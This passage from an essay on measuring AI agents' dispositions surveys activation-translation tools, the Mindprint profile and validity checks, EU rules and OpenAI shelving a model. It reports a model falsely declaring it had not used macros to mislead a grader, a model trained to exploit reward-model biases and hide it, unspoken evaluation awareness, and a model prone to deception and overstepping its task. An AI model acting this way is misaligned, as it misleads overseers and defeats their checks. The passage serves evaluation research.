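Anthropic's answer is to translate the activations themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one point in a text and describes them in words. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes, so the researchers judge a description by how well the reconstructor does. Training minimises the error

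$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where h is the original list of activations, z is the verbalizer's description and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This removes two of the obstacles Chalmers describes, since researchers do not have to specify the propositions and the output can express plans and suspicions as well as concepts. But the training does not require the descriptions to be true, and they are often partly made up. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring words were more reliable than those that did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about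 the text, not claims about what the model was thinking.

They therefore use the descriptions mainly to generate hypotheses. In one test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer, rather than deciding to deceive the user about the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the point where it gave the answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, also showed that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's result.

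Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes an example of apparent deception from the model's audit. The model was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a line to its program declaring that it had not. According to the descriptions of its internal activity, it was thinking about a grader and treating the line as a way to mislead it. None of this reasoning appeared in its written output.

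Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They translated the activations at 50 random points in each transcript into text descriptions and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 real programming sessions, both about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. More realistic prompts usually lowered the rate and never raised it. But in a blackmail scenario the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because 50 points can miss the relevant passage. The rates are useful for comparing tests but not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

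In the hardest trial, the model had a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the automated judges used in training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI investigator given the translations could identify the motive without seeing any of the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so some of the knowledge in its translations may have come from its own weights. Translations from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

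### The position in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain fully how a network's parts produce its behaviour. On 3 December, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its focus towards safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. The team had found complete explanation difficult but was finding it feasible to translate activations into text. Such tools are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

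Lindsey also describes a growing demand for investigations after something has gone wrong, such as when a model tries to cover up a disallowed action. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The translations cannot cover everything, partly because they take so much computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 fragments of text for each point it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 fragments. An agent can easily produce a longer transcript in a day. Projecting activity onto a persona vector takes far less computation, but it only detects traits that somebody has thought to look for.

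Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). The hidden-motive trial shows why, since an evaluator who translated only the later layer would have missed the motive.

### Do evaluators need to know the mechanism?

Voudouris and colleagues argue that measuring dispositions is logically independent of studying mechanisms. For example, an evaluator can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail at mathematics without knowing why it fails.

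This seems right as a claim about what measurement requires, and the work on activations doesn't contradict it. The persona vectors even depend on behavioural measurement, because a judge has to rate the answers first. In practice, though, evaluators need to decide which conditions to vary, and Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mature theory for making that choice.

Internal evidence can help researchers find the cause of a behavior. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and it still did so when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Translations of the model's internal activity showed references to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model seemed to be fixating on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers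 to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They could have measured how often the model switched languages from its outputs alone, but without the internal evidence they might have spent a long time varying the wrong words.

A better behavioral test may separate two agents that have given the same answers so far, so telling them apart does not always require internal evidence. Højmark and colleagues distinguished models that served the grader from models that served other parties by changing the models' beliefs and watching what they did. In the rigged-tool case, an evaluator could have repeated the test with a sum too hard for the model to work out beforehand. If the model then reported the tool's figure, that would also have suggested that it had relied on its own earlier answer in the original test.

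Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two agents that would behave alike under every possible condition, as Block's lookup table and a person might. But this does not matter to an owner who only wants to predict which invoices an agent will pay.

Real evaluations fall between these cases. Two agents may pass every test and still differ in situations that nobody has tried or could safely stage, and internal evidence may then be the only warning before one of them does harm. But such evidence needs controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. An evaluator who finds signs of a hidden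 motive should therefore run the same analysis on a random network, and on a model known not to have the motive, before concluding that the agent has it.

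## Combining the evidence into a profile that can guide decisions

After running all these tests, the owner of an accounts agent might have a Brier score, a rate of cover-ups, some activation readings and several hundred transcripts. The owner then has to make a simpler decision about whether the agent should pay invoices unsupervised. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin propose to connect the test results to this decision with their Machine Mindprint, a profile of how an agent behaves on eight dimensions under stated conditions.

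### The eight dimensions

| Dimension | How an evaluator could probe it |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Mix answerable and unanswerable questions, ask for a confidence level, and compare it with the results |
| Source integrity | Supply missing or contradictory documents and ask which claims came from them, from a tool or from inference |
| Suggestibility resistance | Have a confident, senior or upset user insist on a wrong answer |
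| Context stability | Check late in a long job whether the agent still follows early instructions and knows which files it has opened |
| Expressive alignment | Hold emotional conversations and judge whether the agent comforts the user without encouraging dependence |
| Tool integrity | Make a tool fail and see whether the agent reports the failure or invents a result |
| Drift monitoring | Repeat the other probes after every update |
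| Distributional grounding | Compare word frequencies in the agent's output with those in a large reference text |

Drift monitoring differs from the rest of the profile because it tracks changes in the other scores, so a newly built agent would have no drift score.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also set five design principles. Evaluators should give behaviour priority over self-report, and check an agent's claim to be careful as they would any other output. The profile should describe dispositions, such as regularly inventing citations when evidence runs out, rather than isolated mistakes, such as a single invented citation. Evaluators should vary the wording, the emotional tone and the order of the evidence, because an agent can memorise fixed questions. They should limit their conclusions to the domain they tested, and publish confidence intervals along with the conditions under which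 the results hold.

The first principle is well supported, because questionnaires predicted models' behavior poorly. The last principle would change ordinary practice, since most benchmark papers report no uncertainty.

### From a profile to permission to act

The Trust Protocol is the procedure for using a Mindprint to decide what an agent may do. For the accounts agent, an evaluator would first define each dimension by a test with set conditions and a scoring rule, then run a battery of probes many times with varied prompts. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin list six families of probes that a battery should include. None is specifically about tools, so this evaluator would have to add some tool-use probes.

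Next, the evaluator interprets the scores for the agent's intended job. Tool integrity matters more than warmth for paying invoices, but warmth may matter more for a companion chatbot. The owner can then approve the agent, supervise it, restrict it or decline to use it. For example, the owner might let an agent match invoices on its own but require a person to approve payments.

A second system, the Trust Engine, checks individual outputs while the agent works, because a generally reliable agent can still get a particular payment wrong. Before the payment goes out, the Trust Engine might check that the amount matches the invoice and that the agent actually received the bank's reply it describes. It can then allow the payment, block it or refer the decision to a person.

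The evaluator also repeats the probes over time. Each profile comes with a "Validity Passport", which records the model version, tools, memory settings, domain, test date and when the profile expires.

The paper does not say which scores should lead to which decision. Sometimes the owner can work this out from the costs. If a wrong payment loses £2,000 and a human check costs £10 and always catches the error, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 0.5%. But the owner needs to know the error rate in ordinary work to use this rule. A suggestibility score of 80 out of 100 doesn't provide it, and neither does a rate from scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. The owner would have to run the agent on real invoices for a while, with people checking every payment, to find out how the scores relate to errors.

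### No agent has a Mindprint yet

*Machine Psychometrics* describes the profile in detail but contains no scores for any agent. Its authors have published data on only one of the eight dimensions, distributional grounding, in a separate study.

In that study, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, gave six models the same 100 prompts, covering news, medicine, law, computer code and social media. They split each model's output into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and ranked the tokens from most to least common. The frequency of the token at rank r closely followed

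$$f(r) = \frac{C}{(r+q)^s}$$

where C sets the overall scale, q flattens the curve among the commonest tokens, and s controls how quickly it falls among the rarer ones. This curve explained more than 94% of the variation in 34 of 36 fits.

To score a new passage, they look for words that are much more prominent in it than in Wikipedia. For example, "phosphorylation" ranks about 45,000th in Wikipedia, so if it ranks third in a short paragraph, its deviation is log₂(45,000/3), or nearly 14 bits. They hope this will make invented names and details stand out, but an accurate paragraph about biochemistry would stand out too.

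On three existing tests of errors and made-up content, the method had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Slower methods that ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers disagree reach about 0.75. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin present their method as a first filter that needs little compute, and they acknowledge that it cannot detect a false statement in ordinary vocabulary. It would therefore miss a false report from the accounts agent that a supplier has been paid.

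The study may be more useful for monitoring drift. The fitted value of q ranged from 1.63 to 3.69 across the six models, while its sampling error for any one model was at most 0.10. An auditor might therefore notice if a provider replaced a model without changing its name. The auditor would need to use the same prompts each time, because the curves differed more between subjects such as news and code than between models. Otherwise, a change in what customers ask about could look like a change of model.

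Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest that regulators require current Mindprints for high-stakes uses. They work for a company in the field, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea. That is a good reason for other people to test the idea, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### Checking that the traits are real

A profile that lists eight traits may not measure eight different traits. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking this by measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, in the same group of subjects. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different traits measured by the same method. If they don't, the scores probably depend more on the method than on the trait.

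Suppose an evaluator uses two methods to measure suggestibility resistance and source integrity in 100 agents. One method uses short questions with fixed scoring rules. The other stages days of office work, and people judge the transcripts. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Scores compared (invented numbers) | Profile that passes | Profile that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestibility resistance, questions and office work | 0.60 | 0.15 |
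| Source integrity, questions and office work | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| The two traits, both from questions | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| The two traits, both from office work | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Suggestibility resistance from questions, source integrity from office work | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Source integrity from questions, suggestibility resistance from office work | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In the profile that passes, agents that resist pressure or show source integrity in the short questions also tend to do so at work. The correlations are 0.60 for resisting pressure and 0.55 for source integrity, well above the 0.25 and 0.30 between different traits measured the same way.

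In the failing profile, an agent's score for resisting pressure in the questions is a poor predictor of whether it resists pressure at work (0.15), but a good predictor of its source integrity score from the same questions (0.70). Perhaps some agents recognise short questions as a test and give the careful answer to all of them. If so, the evaluator has measured that one habit twice and labelled it as two different traits.

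A profile could also fail if every correlation were about 0.60. The scores would agree across methods, but they would probably all reflect one thing, such as general capability, since stronger models may do better on every test. Comparing agents of similar capability would help show whether the scores reflect anything else.

In Jung and colleagues' study, models' scores on questionnaires about sexism and racism were correlated, as they are in people, but did not agree with the models' behaviour on the matching tasks. This disagreement between two measures of the same trait does not show whether the questionnaire or the task was at fault.

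The two methods need to be independent. If one language model judges both, its preferences could make the scores agree. Running both tests in one conversation can have a similar effect, as Kocielnik and colleagues found for sycophancy. Activation readings could serve as a third method, though persona vectors are not fully independent of behavioural ratings.

The choice of traits matters too. An agent that never changed its mind would do well on both tests of resistance to suggestion. To rule out stubbornness, the evaluator should also measure whether the agent accepts valid corrections.

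Finding enough agents may be the hardest part. With 100 agents, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.71. With 12, the number of models in Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' study, the interval is 0.04 to 0.87, which is too wide to distinguish the two profiles in the table. Many models also share designs and training data, so 100 of them would provide less information than 100 unrelated subjects.

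The rival battery of 28 tendencies has not passed this check either. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* aims for each item to measure only one tendency. But GPT-5.1 rated each item only against the rubric it was written for, so the ratings don't show whether an item about cooperativeness also measures agreeableness.

### Coaching, ranking and domains

Developers will train their models to do well on any profile that affects sales or regulation. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin expect this and warn that a model can learn to say "I may be wrong" without becoming better calibrated. They argue that evaluators should keep generating new variations of their tests, because wording, tone, authority and evidence can be combined in too many ways for any model to memorise.

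That resolves the worry about memorised questions, but a model that can tell it is being tested could behave differently even on questions it has never seen. More variations of a recognisable test would not help.

Training on the probes can improve the trait itself, for example if practice at resisting pushy users makes an agent resist them everywhere. To check, an evaluator could keep one of the two methods secret from the developer. If training raised the score on the short questions but not on the secret office work, the developer would have coached the model for the test. This secrecy conflicts with the paper's call for open protocols and shared datasets, though evaluators could publish their methods and keep some of the items private.

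Another objection is that buyers will combine the eight scores into one and rank agents by it. The proponents reply that a report should present a risk profile with confidence intervals and limits, and that a Mindprint without them would become "a new form of leaderboard." They also want each dimension's weight to depend on the domain, which makes a universal ranking harder to defend. For example, suppose agent A scores 90 for calibration and 60 for expressive alignment, while agent B scores 70 and 85. If calibration gets 80% of the weight and expressive alignment gets the rest, A leads by 84 to 73. If calibration gets only 30%, B leads by 80.5 to 69.

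But buyers can still rank agents within each domain, and the Trust Engine reduces its checks to a single trust score. An average can hide a serious weakness, so an agent that invents bank replies might do well overall because it is polite and well calibrated. For high-stakes work, requiring a minimum score on each important dimension would be safer, because strength on one could not make up for failure on another.

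The objection about domains is more serious. An agent may resist pressure over arithmetic but give in to a grieving user, so a single suggestibility score would mislead anyone relying on it for the second case. The proponents agree and restrict each Mindprint to the domains in which it was tested. This makes the profile more accurate but requires much more testing. They discuss seven areas of use, so a full set would have 56 scores for each version of an agent.

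If an agent needs a different score in every domain, it may not have a general trait. We can test this by adapting Campbell and Fiske's check to compare domains instead of methods. If calibration is a general trait, agents that are well calibrated in medicine should also tend to be well calibrated in law. If they aren't, "calibration in medicine" could still be a useful measure for a hospital, but it would be wrong to call it part of the agent's general character.

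### Decisions that already depend on tendencies

Regulators and developers are already acting without a validated profile. The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models.

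The text of that chapter, which the institute hosts as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns." It lists ten as possible sources of large-scale risk:

- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values
- using capabilities in harmful ways, such as to deceive
- hallucinating, spreading misinformation or obscuring sources
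- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- acting without reasonable regard for the law
- harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or power-seeking
- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate, or coming into conflict, with other AI systems.

The Mindprint covers some of this list, especially the fourth item, but none of its eight dimensions is about power-seeking, lawlessness or collusion. A good Mindprint would therefore not be enough to show that a model was safe in the Code's sense.

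Companies that sign the Code must describe a model's propensities in a report to the EU's AI Office before release. But the risk levels they use to decide whether a release is acceptable must be "defined in terms of model capabilities, and may additionally incorporate model propensities." A company could report a worrying propensity without having built it into its risk levels, though it must still justify its conclusion that the overall risk is acceptable. The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It does not list construct validity, which Campbell and Fiske's check tests.

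A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 shows that evidence about a model's tendencies can lead a developer to cancel its release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help, in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed that it would not release the model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

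The problem was the model's alignment rather than its capability. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task.

OpenAI could act on these results without solving all the problems of measurement. Comparing a model with its predecessors on the same tests is easier than estimating how often it will deceive people in ordinary use. Bad results are also easier to act on than good ones. A model that recognises a test would usually have a reason to behave better, so evaluation awareness is more likely to explain a pass than a failure. A developer needs much better evidence that the tests measure what they are supposed to before it approves a model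 because it behaved well.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to withhold the model but objects that a private company should not be making such decisions. The EU Code only partly addresses this objection, because signatories have to justify a release to the AI Office but still write their own criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to proceed.

The Code also asks developers to give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, usually including the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators could then profile the model with and without its safeguards and compare their results with the developer's.
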